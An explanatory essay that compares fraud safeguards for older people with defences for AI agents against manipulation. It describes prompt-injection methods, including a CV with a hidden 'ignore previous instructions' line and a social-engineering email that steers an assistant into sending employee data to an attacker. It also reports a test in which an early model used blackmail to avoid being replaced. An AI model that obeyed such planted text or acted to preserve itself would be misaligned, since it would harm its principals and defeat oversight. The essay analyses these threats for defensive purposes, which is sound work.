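# What protecting vulnerable people from fraud teaches about shielding AI agents from manipulation

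## How people are defrauded and how AI agents are manipulated

Elder financial exploitation is the illegal or improper use of an older adult's money or property, whether by a stranger or by someone the victim knows. Banks and regulators guard against it by temporarily stopping suspicious payments, inviting customers to name a person the bank may call, imposing waiting periods and training counter staff to ask questions. AI agents, which are language models that take actions such as sending email or paying bills, now face attackers who use much the same tricks. Both are social engineering, which means using deception or pressure to get someone to act against their own interest or the interest of whoever they act for. Whether safeguards for people would also protect agents depends on how each kind of deception works.

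### Strangers, relatives and payments the victim makes

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, analyzed 155,415 reports of suspicious activity that banks and other firms filed in the year to June 2023. Its April 2024 analysis, *Elder Financial Exploitation*, distinguishes elder scams, in which the victim sends money to a stranger or impostor, from elder theft, in which a trusted person takes it. About 80 percent of the reports concerned scams. Adult children were the most frequent culprits in the thefts, in nearly 40 percent of cases.

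Estimates of money lost give a very different picture. AARP (2023), the American organisation for older people, put yearly losses at $28.3 billion and attributed nearly three-fourths of them to people the victim knew. FinCEN counted reports and AARP counted dollars, which explains part of the gap. Underreporting explains some of the rest, since AARP estimates that 87.5 percent of people exploited by someone they know never tell the authorities, compared with a third of those exploited by strangers. FinCEN warns that its 80 percent figure may only show what firms report.

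It is also unclear which kind costs more per case. Carlin, Umar and Yi, in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*, cite a US consumer regulator's sample of 1,051 cases in which the average loss was $50,200 when the victim knew the perpetrator and $17,000 when the perpetrator was a stranger. FinCEN's more recent reports show larger sums in scams, but those sums include payments that never went through.

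The totals are just as uncertain. Americans aged 60 and over told the Federal Trade Commission that they lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, up from $600 million in 2020 (Novak 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*). The Commission estimates that the true cost is between $13.5 billion and $119.5 billion. The FBI, which counts only internet crime, recorded $7.7 billion in reported losses for the same age group (AARP, *New FBI Report*). Because so much fraud goes unreported, a drop in reports after a new safeguard doesn't necessarily mean that fraud has dropped.

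British banks keep separate statistics for two kinds of payment fraud. In unauthorised fraud, a third party makes the payment, for example with a stolen card, while in an authorised payment scam, known in Britain as authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim makes it. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025) describes APP fraud as tricking someone into sending money to a fraudster who pretends to be a genuine payee. Passwords, card chips and one-time codes check that the person ordering a payment is the account holder. In APP fraud that person is the account holder, so these checks pass.

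The figures fit this account. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, puts unauthorised losses in 2025 at £703.4 million, down 5 percent. Banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take this way. Losses to authorised scams rose 19 percent to £576.4 million. Within that total, losses mostly fell for scams that divert a payment meant for a genuine payee, such as a solicitor, where the bank can check whether the name on the account matches the name the customer typed. Losses rose 35 percent, to £437 million, for scams in which victims pay the person they mean to pay, but that person is a fraudster posing as an investment adviser or romantic partner. UK Finance believes customers who trust the payee are likely to go ahead whatever the on-screen warning says. The rise is probably less sudden than it looks, because victims of investment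 and romance scams can take years to realise what happened, and some of the cases logged in 2025 began years earlier.

### Four safeguards for people

A hold is a temporary stop on a suspicious payment so that someone can check it before the money leaves. Many American holds are based on the Model Act, a template law that state securities regulators approved in 2016. Thirty states had adopted provisions like it by 2020, according to Carlin and colleagues. Under the Act, a broker or investment adviser who reasonably believes that a payout will result in exploitation may delay it for up to 15 to 25 days. The firm must investigate and send the results to state officials, who can allow ten more days. Firms already had to report suspicious payouts before the Act, but reporting did little good once the money had gone.

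The same law lets the firm call a trusted contact, someone the customer has named in advance. Privacy rules had previously been an obstacle to such calls. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Elder Financial Exploitation*, issued jointly with other US regulators, notes that a trusted contact typically cannot see the account or make transactions. A power of attorney, by contrast, gives someone else control. Relatives commit so much of the theft that the contact may be the thief, and the Model Act does not require advisers to make the call.

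A cooling-off period is a fixed wait, or a right to cancel, meant to give people time to reconsider a decision. A familiar example is the right to return goods bought from a doorstep seller. Everyone who makes that kind of purchase gets the same few days, so nobody has to suspect or investigate fraud. The protection depends entirely on the buyer reconsidering, whereas a hold brings in somebody else.

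Teller scripts are set questions and steps that bank staff follow when a withdrawal or transfer looks wrong. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff learn to recognise warning signs and alert the police. UK Finance describes a case from April 2025 in which two customers had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering and came back to the branch for another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both men. In FinCEN's reports, scam victims at the counter often seemed nervous, gave inconsistent reasons for the payment, or had someone on the phone directing them. Criminals appear to know that staff notice these signs, and they favour cash machines and payment apps, where no staff are present to question the customer.

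### What an AI agent is and how prompt injection works

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a "token") at a time. An agent is a language model connected to tools. When the model produces a command in the right format, the surrounding software carries it out, for example by opening a web page or sending a message. The software then adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model is working from at that moment, and the model produces its next step. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal.

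Payment companies are already building schemes meant to let AI agents pay on a user's behalf. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) points to two of them, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, and observes that an attacker now needs to deceive only the agent, not the user.

The best-known way to manipulate an AI agent is prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent will read so that it does something its principal did not ask for. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's system uses a model to assess whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. One candidate adds a hidden instruction to their CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The model receives the recruiter's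 request and the CV as one stretch of text, and may follow the candidate's instruction as readily as the recruiter's.

Older software had a similar flaw, called SQL injection, in which a visitor to a website typed a database command into an ordinary form and the database ran it. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. David C argues that language models allow no such fix, because a model doesn't separate instructions from data and only ever predicts the next token from everything so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to its principal's instructions, or by marking outside material as data. Neither method creates the kind of boundary a database has, and David C thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never have a complete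 fix.

### OpenAI's comparison and Schneier's

Early prompt injections could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include orders for any AI that visited the page. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering. Its example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email opens with a pleasantry, refers to a meeting last Thursday and lists some routine tasks about a restructuring. Further down, it says that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system", which belongs to the attacker. In testing, the email worked half the time. It reads like office mail rather than an order to ignore previous instructions, and it gives the agent a reason to think the request is legitimate.

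A commonly recommended defence is a filter between the agent and the outside world that separates malicious text from ordinary text. OpenAI points out that to stop an email like this one, the filter would have to detect a lie, often without the facts that would expose it. OpenAI therefore proposes assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what they can achieve.

Customer service offers a model for protecting AI agents from manipulation. A company employs someone to give refunds and gift cards to customers with a grievance. The employee means to serve the company but has to listen to outsiders, some of whom lie about a missing refund or make threats. The company gives the employee rules but expects that they will sometimes be fooled anyway. So it also has a computer system that flags suspicious emails and caps the refunds any one customer can receive, however convincing the customer's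 story is. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human employee would have in the agent's position, and build those. ChatGPT's controls include a confirmation step before certain data leave the conversation.

OpenAI cites its own experience as evidence that attacks have changed, but it gives no figures on how many attacks of each type it sees, and it sells the agents in question. The design advice does not depend on that evidence, however. David C reaches much the same conclusion from the way models process text, and recommends ordinary software limits on what the system can do rather than relying on keeping bad text out.

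In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier also uses the example of a worker behind a counter. A driver at a fast-food window orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it. Schneier credits several layers of defence. People have instincts about risk, especially when a step is hard to undo, and they learn from repeated dealings whom to trust. Their employers add procedures and a manager to ask. Together these give the worker a sense of what belongs in the job.

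People also have what Schneier calls an "interruption reflex," which makes them stop and reconsider when something feels off. He argues that models lack this reflex, that they reduce the layers of a situation to similarity between texts, and that training pushes them to produce an answer when a worker would ask the boss. He concludes that current models are far more gullible than people and fall for flattery and false urgency that would not fool a child.

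The claim about the reflex is plausible, but the essay supports it with anecdotes, and some of them count against it. Schneier recalls a man who telephoned fast-food restaurants in the 1990s and 2000s, posed as a police officer and talked managers into strip-searching their employees, even though the managers had instincts, training and a chain of command. He also describes slow frauds, in which the scammer builds trust over many contacts. These work because nothing feels wrong until late, so a reflex that depends on unease gives little protection from someone skilled at preventing it. Schneier attributes the missing reflex to engineering, which suggests that developers could add a pause outside the model, much as a bank can place a hold on a customer's payment.

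OpenAI and Schneier disagree about whether better models will resist manipulation. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a human employee, but adds that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost. Schneier says prompt injection cannot be solved with today's models, and does not know whether a model can be made immune while it receives trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel.

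Schneier and OpenAI are partly answering different questions. A human employee also hears the company's rules and a swindler's story through the same channel, so a shared channel rules out a guarantee, but a model could still do better than people. OpenAI predicts only that a model will do better. The available test results fit both positions. In the November 2026 experiments by He and colleagues, the strongest models gave way far less often than the weakest, but attackers succeeded against every model. The disagreement changes little for someone deciding how much money an agent may spend this year. Even Schneier's remedy, a system trained narrowly on food orders that passes everything else to a manager, limits what a fooled agent can do.

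### Customer, teller or bank

An AI agent under attack resembles several parties to a bank fraud, and the one we compare it to affects which safeguards we think of. He et al. in effect treat the agent as the defrauded customer. The attackers in their paper impersonate people the user knows, build trust over many messages, and then ask for money, which the agent can send. On this view, the agent needs the same safeguards as a vulnerable customer: a hold on unusual payments, a wait before large ones, and someone to call.

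OpenAI's refund clerk is closer to the teller, an employee who handles other people's money and is regularly lied to. Banks protect tellers with scripts, cash limits and a supervisor, rather than by asking them to take more time over a decision. They design these safeguards on the assumption that staff will make mistakes.

The third comparison is with the bank that carries out the order. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. The natural remedies concern who gave the order and whether they were entitled to give it. Under a rule that David C passes on from an online discussion, a model's privileges would drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading email from a stranger would then lose access to any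 tools the stranger should not use.

In an authorised scam, such as when a pensioner sends savings to a false investment adviser, the order comes from the person entitled to give it. But when a hidden line in an email makes an agent send a payment, the order comes from an outsider with no authority, and a system that tracked where instructions came from could in principle refuse it. The bank cannot tell the two cases apart, because in both it sees valid credentials and a properly formed order. Tracing instructions also does not help if the attacker lies to the agent about the facts, so that the agent pays a false invoice while doing the job its principal gave it.

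None of the comparisons is complete, partly because the losses fall on different people. A defrauded customer loses their own money, at least at first. British rules now shift much of that loss to payment firms, and the Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that between October 2024 and March 2026 victims got back 88 percent of the money lost in cases the rules cover. An agent loses its principal's money, and even when He and colleagues give the agent its own allowance, someone else has funded it.

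A bank that stops a customer's payment interferes with an adult's right to spend their own money, and has to justify the delay to that customer. A principal who caps an agent's spending restricts only what the agent may do with the principal's money. When a bank calls a customer to check a payment, it is asking the person the scammer has already convinced. An agent's software can instead ask the principal, who in most attacks has had no contact with the manipulator.

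## Why each safeguard should work, and which human traits it assumes

A bank that holds a payment for a day could stop a fraud in four ways. The victim may calm down and see the request differently, or may mention it to a friend who recognises the scam. Bank staff may discover that the receiving account belongs to a criminal. The delay may also add so much time and risk for the scammer that the fraud is no longer profitable. The first two ways require a human victim, but the last two do not, so they could also protect an AI agent.

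The other safeguards for people also combine several mechanisms.

| Safeguard | How it could work | What it needs from the person or agent under manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Hold or cooling-off period | Emotion fades | Feelings that weaken with time |
| Hold or cooling-off period | The victim talks to someone | Friends or relatives, and a willingness to confide in them |
| Hold | The bank investigates | Nothing |
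| Hold | Waiting costs the scammer money | Nothing |
| Trusted contact | The contact talks the victim out of paying | Trust or affection |
| Trusted contact | The contact tells the bank what is normal for this customer | Nothing |
| Trusted contact with a veto | The contact refuses the payment | Nothing |
| Teller script | Questions make the victim think again | An ability to reconsider |
| Teller script | Nerves or inconsistent answers expose the scam | Visible emotion, difficulty lying |
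| Teller script | Fixed steps tell staff when to call a manager or the police | Nothing |
| Warning | It supplies a fact the victim lacks | Attention, and more trust in the warning than in the scammer |

### Urgency, authority and desire

Scammers usually want the money at once. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) explains this with the Time principle, which holds that people who must make an important choice quickly reason less and rely more on feeling. Frank Stajano is a computer security researcher at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson co-presented *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series whose team performed cons on members of the public, filmed them with hidden cameras and returned the money. They drew their seven principles from several hundred of these cons.

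Stajano and Wilson's Social Compliance principle is that society trains people not to question authority. In one episode, Wilson posed as a police officer and ordered a man who was buying a car to stay in his seat. The man sat there for more than 20 minutes while the team drove off with the car and his money. The Need and Greed principle is that anyone who knows what a person badly wants can manipulate them. It covers desperate needs, such as money for an operation, as well as greed.

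Television is a selective source of evidence. When the team set up a fake recruitment agency to collect personal details, one applicant refused to give hers, and the producer left her out of the broadcast. However, psychologists at the University of Exeter also studied postal and email scams by interviewing victims and analyzing the letters. Stajano and Wilson report that the psychologists' findings match four of the seven principles, including these three.

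A delay helps most against time pressure. Waiting doesn't correct a false belief, so someone who thinks a police officer has told them to move their savings will probably still think so the next morning. A day's wait also does little about a need for money or company that has lasted for years.

In *Out of Control* (1996), the economist George Loewenstein offers a theory of why waiting might help. People take "visceral factors" such as hunger, pain, craving, fear and anger sensibly into account when these are weak. When they are strong, they crowd out almost every other goal, and people act against their own interest, often knowingly. Psychologists call this a "hot" state.

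In Loewenstein's mathematical version of this idea, a feeling makes people act as if an immediate action were worth more than they would consider right, and the gap grows as the feeling gets stronger. For future actions the gap nearly disappears, so people can plan sensibly and still act badly when the time comes.

Loewenstein writes that con men are expert at rapidly arousing greed or pity, and that they press for immediate action presumably because they know such feelings subside. He makes this point in passing in a paper mostly about addiction, appetite and pain, and he calls the paper's propositions tentative. The paper also suggests a limit to cooling off. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children found it harder to wait for a better treat when they could see either treat. By the same reasoning, a hold will do little to calm a victim whom the scammer phones every evening.

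### Whether waiting can calm an AI agent

Urgent language can change what a model does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. They then strengthened or weakened those patterns while the model worked.

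Anthropic's summary of the research, published under the same title (2026), describes a test in which the model plays an email assistant and learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model used blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, while strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. In one run, the "desperate" pattern spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left.

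But these patterns mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing at that moment. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of an emotional state held in persistent neural activity, although the model can pick up an emotion from earlier text. They did not test delays, but their findings suggest that a delay alone would not calm the model. If a bank holds an agent's payment for 24 hours and nothing new enters the agent's context, the same alarming email is still there when the model resumes. The model may still give a different answer, because models choose their words partly at random. To get the effect that waiting can have on a person, a developer would have to remove the email or give a fresh copy of the model only the bare facts of the payment.

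### How much a hold could stop

An illustrative calculation gives a sense of how much protection is lost when the party under manipulation cannot cool off. The rates are invented. Suppose that in any hour a victim has a constant chance a of realising the truth, and that outsiders such as bank staff have a constant chance b of detecting the fraud. The probability that neither has happened after d hours is e^(−ad) × e^(−bd), so a hold of d hours stops the payment with probability

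1 − e^(−(a+b)d)

With a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, a 24-hour hold stops about 51 percent of frauds. For an agent whose context hasn't changed, a = 0, and the same hold stops only about 21 percent. The bank would have to hold the agent's payment for 72 hours to get back to 51 percent. If b is also 0 because nobody is checking, a hold of any length stops no frauds.

The model is simplified in several ways. Real rates change over time, since a bank may do all its checking in the first hour, after which further waiting adds little. The two rates also affect each other, because a victim with doubts may call the bank. Victims also differ in how quickly they realise they are being defrauded. If half of them realise at a rate of 0.04 and the other half never do, the average rate is still 0.02, but the hold stops about 46 percent of frauds instead of 51. The formula also assumes that everyone who detects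 a fraud stops it, and it leaves out the harm of delaying honest payments.

To keep a human victim through a 24-hour hold, a scammer must keep them convinced and away from anyone who might intervene. A malicious email can sit in an agent's inbox for a week without further effort from the attacker. So although deterrence doesn't depend on the victim's feelings, it may well be weaker when the target is an agent.

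### Trusted contacts as guardians

According to routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out in 1979, crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no "capable guardian" is there. A capable guardian is anyone whose presence makes a crime less likely, usually an ordinary person such as a neighbour or relative.

In *When scripts and guardianship unite*, Leclerc and Reynald say a guardian must be available, monitor what is going on and be willing to intervene. They divide the process into 12 steps, including noticing the offence, taking responsibility, deciding to act, discouraging the offender and reporting the incident. In earlier interviews with 217 residents, Reynald found that only 16 percent were willing to intervene directly in a crime near their home, and 20 percent would do nothing. Willingness depended on how responsible and capable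 people felt, and on how much danger they saw.

The 12 steps are a theoretical exercise about crimes in public places, such as purse-snatching, but they also show where a trusted contact can fail. If the bank never calls a customer's daughter, she cannot notice the payment. If the bank does call but she has no power over the account, she can only try to persuade her father. She may also decide that his money is none of her business. A rule that requires her approval gives her both the responsibility and the power to act.

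Research is mixed on whether relatives protect people from strangers. DeLiema, in *Fraud versus financial abuse and the influence of social relationships*, summarises a study of 53 cases from an elder abuse centre in California. People defrauded by strangers were less likely to have children, and had fewer relatives nearby, than people exploited by someone they trusted. DeLiema concludes that strangers mostly defrauded people when no guardian was present. But the comparison partly builds in that result, because people without children cannot be exploited by their children. Comparing fraud victims with people who had not lost money would be more informative.

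In *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 823 people aged 60 or over in households that US postal inspectors knew had answered mail scams. Lonelier people reported being defrauded more often. But people who lived with others, saw more of friends and family, or asked people they trusted for financial advice reported about as many incidents as everyone else. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that victims may keep offers secret, as scammers tell them to, and that a trusted friend sometimes recommends the fraudulent scheme.

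Guardians may still help despite these results. Every household in the survey had already answered a scam, so the sample excludes older people whose relatives kept them from ever replying. Some respondents may also have started asking for advice because they kept losing money. But the survey does undermine the idea that having company is enough to protect people, since a relative who doesn't know about a payment cannot stop it.

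Parti (2023), in *What is a capable guardian to older fraud victims?*, distinguishes social guardians, such as relatives, from technical ones, such as a credit freeze, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in someone's name. Victims often hide their losses from their families, so relatives step in late, while a freeze is already in place. In Parti's survey of 2,589 Americans, victims aged 55 and over had more technical guardians than non-victims of the same age, perhaps because some added them after a loss, so the survey cannot show how well these guardians work.

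An agent has no family, but technical guardians and its principal can protect it. Leclerc and Reynald's requirements apply with little change. Someone or something has to be available when the agent acts, see what it is about to do, and have the power to stop it. Availability may be the hardest requirement to meet, since an agent can make a payment in seconds while its principal is asleep.

### Scripts and warnings

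Teller scripts affect the teller as well as the customer. Stajano and Wilson describe the "human protocols" that armed forces use when people must react quickly to danger, such as when a guard challenges a stranger at a checkpoint. The protocol makes the guard do checks that someone in a hurry would skip. It can also relieve the guard of a stressful responsibility. Similarly, a teller who would hesitate to tell a customer that they are being fooled can follow the bank's procedure. Developers can build similar fixed steps into the software around an agent.

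The part of a script that works on the customer is harder to transfer to agents, because it relies on the nervousness and contradictions that FinCEN's reports describe. An agent that has accepted a false invoice isn't lying when it says the invoice is genuine, and it shows no nervousness. When questioned, it may just repeat the attacker's story. The questions become useful when software checks the answers against other records, such as the account number the supplier used last year.

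The records used to verify a request must not come from the attacker. Early episodes of *The Real Hustle* advised viewers to check a police officer's identity by calling the number on the badge. Stajano and Wilson point out that a fraudster can print an accomplice's number there, and later episodes told viewers to look up the police station in the phone book. In another con, a fake police officer gave a barman an ordinary green marker and said it detected counterfeit money. The barman carefully tested three counterfeit £20 notes with it and accepted them all. An agent that verifies an invoice by following a link in the same email is also relying on a check that the attacker may have supplied.

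Warnings depend more on the victim than other safeguards do. The computer scientist Tyler Moore argues in *Stopping Advance-Payment Scams in Advance* that people already under a scammer's influence usually ignore warnings or accept the scammer's excuse for doing so, and that most victims see the advice only after losing their money. Even a wary person may guard against the wrong thing. When Wilson dressed as a valet in Las Vegas, one driver refused to let him park the car because someone had robbed the driver that way before. Wilson invited him to park at the front, where Wilson could watch the car, then asked for the keys, and the driver handed them over.

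A developer can show a model a warning before every decision, so forgetting is less of a problem than it is for people. But the warning is then text in the same context as the attacker's message, and that message can include a reason to disregard the warning.

### Moore's proposal to set limits before a scam begins

Moore proposes letting people restrict large payments before anyone tries to defraud them. This is a form of precommitment, a limit that someone sets in advance and cannot lift in the moment. Loewenstein's example is putting the alarm clock across the room at night because you will be sleepy in the morning and want to turn it off.

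Moore, who presented the idea at a security workshop in Cambridge in March 2025, sets three requirements. Large payments must wait, the bank must notify at least one person the customer has named, and the customer must not be able to bypass either rule. A stronger version would require the contact's approval. The rules would apply to payments above a threshold, by default $10,000 or $15,000, which customers could adjust to their own spending. The wait could be 24 hours, or up to 30 days unless the contact confirms sooner that the payment is genuine.

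Customers would make these choices when they open an account, much as they name beneficiaries, and the bank would remind existing customers to review them. They could change the settings later, but only when no large payment was pending, and the change would take effect after a delay. Moore wants the choices made early because a scammer cannot talk customers into lifting a limit that they have no power to lift during the scam. In the victims' stories Moore uses, bank staff and others voiced doubts but did not block the payments.

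Moore bases the threshold on FBI figures for 2021 to 2023, in which victims of the scams he hopes to stop lost an average of $34,154 each. But a few very large losses can pull up an average. DeLiema and colleagues cite median losses of between $675 and $1,750 per incident for victims aged 60 and over, far below Moore's threshold. His plan would protect life savings from a single large transfer, but it would miss most everyday fraud unless the bank also added up smaller payments. Moore acknowledges that scammers might split payments to stay under the limit, but counts this as a partial success because splitting slows them down and gives the bank more chances to notice.

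Other workshop participants raised harder objections. Kyle Beadle and Kieron Ivy Turk pointed out that a violent partner could force a victim to name the partner as the contact, then block the money the victim needed to escape. Moore replied that a high threshold would leave smaller transfers unaffected, which helps only if escaping costs less than the threshold. Susan Landau had once needed to move a large sum at short notice while a relative was travelling in Patagonia, and worried that people would name only one contact and be stuck if that person couldn't be reached. Landau also wanted data on the problem, and on what banks already do, before anyone introduced such a scheme. Luis Saavedra asked how to keep older customers from seeing the scheme as a loss of liberty or an admission of senility.

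Jean Martina suggested having several contacts and choosing among them at random, so that an attacker would not know whom to target. Jean Camp wanted the contacts not to know about each other. Moore proposed paying a company to act as the contact, as trust companies already do for people with no suitable relative. This would solve the problem of a missing or abusive relative, and a specialist might be better at spotting scams. But a company would lack the personal bond that might persuade a reluctant victim, although a company that can block a payment may not need to persuade anyone.

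Kamil Malinka described Czech police cases in which victims still wanted to complete the payment after the police or their bank told them about the fraud. This supports Moore's ban on overrides but also shows how unpleasant the ban could be to enforce. Loewenstein's theory suggests that few people would volunteer for such a ban, because people underestimate how strongly future feelings will affect them. In one study he cites, most pregnant women said they did not want anaesthesia during childbirth, but most of them changed their minds once labour began.

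Precommitment can hold people to the worse of two decisions. The women in that study may have decided better during labour than before it, since they then knew how much it hurt. A bank that enforces a customer's earlier choice must assume that the earlier judgement was sounder. Limits on an agent don't set a person's earlier wishes against their later ones, although they can still cause false alarms and delays.

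For an agent, Moore's third requirement means that the limit has to be in software the model cannot change. Telling the model never to pay more than $500 leaves the decision with the model, which is what the attacker is trying to persuade. The principal will sometimes need to raise the limit, and an attacker may use the agent to request an increase, so Moore's delay on settings changes would be useful here too. At the workshop, Luca Allodi raised the closest human parallel, the case of Heartland Tri-State Bank in Kansas, where scammers deceived the chief executive and the bank lost its funds. Moore conceded that the plan would not work in every scenario.

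### When a second reviewer helps

A contact with a veto is one kind of independent check, a review by someone the manipulator hasn't reached and who doesn't share the first party's weaknesses. Developers could use a second AI model for this, but it would help less if the same trick fools both models.

Suppose an attacker fools each of two reviewers 10 percent of the time, and both must approve a payment. If their mistakes are independent, the attacker fools both 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If both reviewers have error rate p and their errors have correlation r, the chance of fooling both is p² + r × p(1 − p). With a correlation of 0.5, this is 5.5 percent. If the reviewers are identical, it is 10 percent, the same as with one reviewer.

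*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three models from different companies on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters. Putting 0.77 into the formula gives about 7.9 percent, compared with 1.9 to 3.7 percent for the human range. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the formula is for yes-or-no mistakes, and forecasters who miss the same surprising event will have similar errors even if they reason independently.

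Buying the second model from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more often when they were wrong.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions. For payments, this suggests letting one reviewer's objection stop a transfer, rather than requiring a majority. With 15 reviewers, though, that rule would probably also stop many honest payments.

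None of these three studies involved an attacker. A fraudster could test a message on several models and send only the version that fools them all, which would make the models' errors more alike than they are on an ordinary exam. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. The principal, who knows whether they ordered the payment, may be a better check than another model reading the same email.

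### When the attacker can keep trying

A low failure rate is less reassuring when attempts take little effort. If an attack on an agent works 1 percent of the time, the probability that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. For 300 attempts, it is about 95 percent.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and they may not be. The 1 percent might mean that the attack always works on one agent in every 100 and never on the others. Then repeating it against the same agent would not raise the chance of success. But an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. The calculation also leaves out the defender's response and the size of the loss, which a spending limit can keep small even when an attack succeeds.

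People who have turned down several strange requests may become suspicious of the next. An agent that starts each task with an empty context has no record of earlier attempts, so the surrounding software has to count them. If the software blocked a sender after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success would fall to about 10 percent until they opened a new email account.

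## Evidence from changes in law: payment holds, trusted contacts and bank liability

The United States and Britain have both changed what financial firms may or must do about suspicious payments, and researchers have measured what happened afterwards. American states allowed firms to hold payments and call trusted contacts, but did not reward firms that acted or penalise those that didn't. Britain required payment firms to repay most victims of authorised payment scams, but let the firms decide how to prevent the scams. Both changes work mainly through the firm, which the scammer has usually not deceived, so they are relevant to the safeguards most likely to suit an AI agent.

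### What American firms may do

While a firm investigates a payment under the Model Act, it must keep the money in escrow. It sends its findings to officials, including adult protective services, which investigates abuse of vulnerable adults. Five of the states that adopted the Act (Delaware, Kentucky, Texas, Virginia and Washington) gave these powers to all financial institutions. Most gave them only to brokers and investment advisers, so in most of the country the Act does not cover ordinary bank tellers.

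When the firm calls a trusted contact, it may discuss the warning signs it has seen and ask about the customer's mental and physical health. Carlin and colleagues quote guidance for credit unions in which staff tell the contact that the account holder "may be the current target of a scam" and suggest a conversation.

Brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the industry runs under federal supervision. Two of its rules took effect in February 2018, and a Federal Register notice (2021) describes them as national standards for protecting older investors and other vulnerable adults. Rule 4512 requires brokers to ask customers for a trusted contact. Rule 2165 lets brokers hold a payment if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting the customer, but they must then immediately begin an internal review. Long and Mierswa explain in a comment letter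 to FINRA that Rule 2165 covers "specified adults", meaning people aged 65 or over and younger adults with an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests.

| Rule | Who may hold a payment | Whose payment | Longest hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Act, adopted by states from 2016 | Brokers and investment advisers; all financial institutions in five states | Older and vulnerable adults | 15 to 25 days, plus 10 if officials agree |
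| FINRA Rule 2165, in force since 2018 | Brokers | "Specified adults" | 55 business days; FINRA has proposed 145 |
| FINRA Rule 2166, proposed in 2026 | Brokers | Any customer aged 18 or over | 10 business days |
| British delay power, in force since October 2024 | Banks and other payment firms | Any customer | 72 hours beyond the usual deadline |

FINRA wants to extend these powers. In January 2026, its *Regulatory Notice 26-02* proposed raising the longest hold under Rule 2165 from 55 to 145 business days, or about seven months. In August, FINRA (2026) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator that must approve its rules, to accept the change. Firms could add the extra time in three blocks of 30 business days, but only when government authorities need longer to investigate. Firms could also call the trusted contact an "emergency contact", a term FINRA hopes more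 customers will recognise.

The same filing contains a new Rule 2166, which FINRA calls a "speed bump". It would let a broker who reasonably believes that fraud is under way delay any adult's withdrawal or trade for up to 10 business days, twice as long as FINRA first suggested, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* (2026).

The January version would have made firms notify the trusted contact whenever they used the new rule. SIFMA (2026), a trade body for American securities firms, objected that firms resolve many fraud cases just by telling the customer, and that calling someone else could cause delays or annoy a customer who is not vulnerable. SIFMA represents the firms that would have to make the calls, but its argument is reasonable when the customer hasn't noticed the fraud. It is weaker when the customer already trusts the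 scammer more than the broker.

NASAA (2026), the association of state regulators that wrote the Model Act, pointed out the opposite problem: some firms ask for a trusted contact without explaining in writing when they might call that person. Customers who don't know what the contact is for have little reason to name one.

### Comparing states before and after the Model Act

Three states had laws like the Model Act before 2016, and another 27 passed them between 2016 and 2020. This staggered timing gave Carlin and colleagues something close to an experiment. If all states had changed their laws on the same day, nobody could have separated the effect of the Act from everything else that happened that year. With some states changing and others not, the researchers could calculate

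effect = (change in adopting states) − (change in other states over the same period)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reports of exploitation rise from 1.0 to 1.9 a month in the average county of an adopting state, and from 1.0 to 2.1 elsewhere. The estimated effect is 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 reports a month, although reports went up in both places. Actual reports rose nationally throughout the period, so the "fall" in the results is relative to what would otherwise have happened.

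The method assumes that reports in both groups of states would have followed the same path without the Act. Nobody can test this directly, but reports in the two groups moved in parallel before adoption, and the date of adoption had no clear relation to a state's rate of abuse, its income or its share of older residents. Some of the timing was accidental. In Florida, for example, the bill had passed the House twice by September 2019 but not the Senate, which had an unusually busy schedule.

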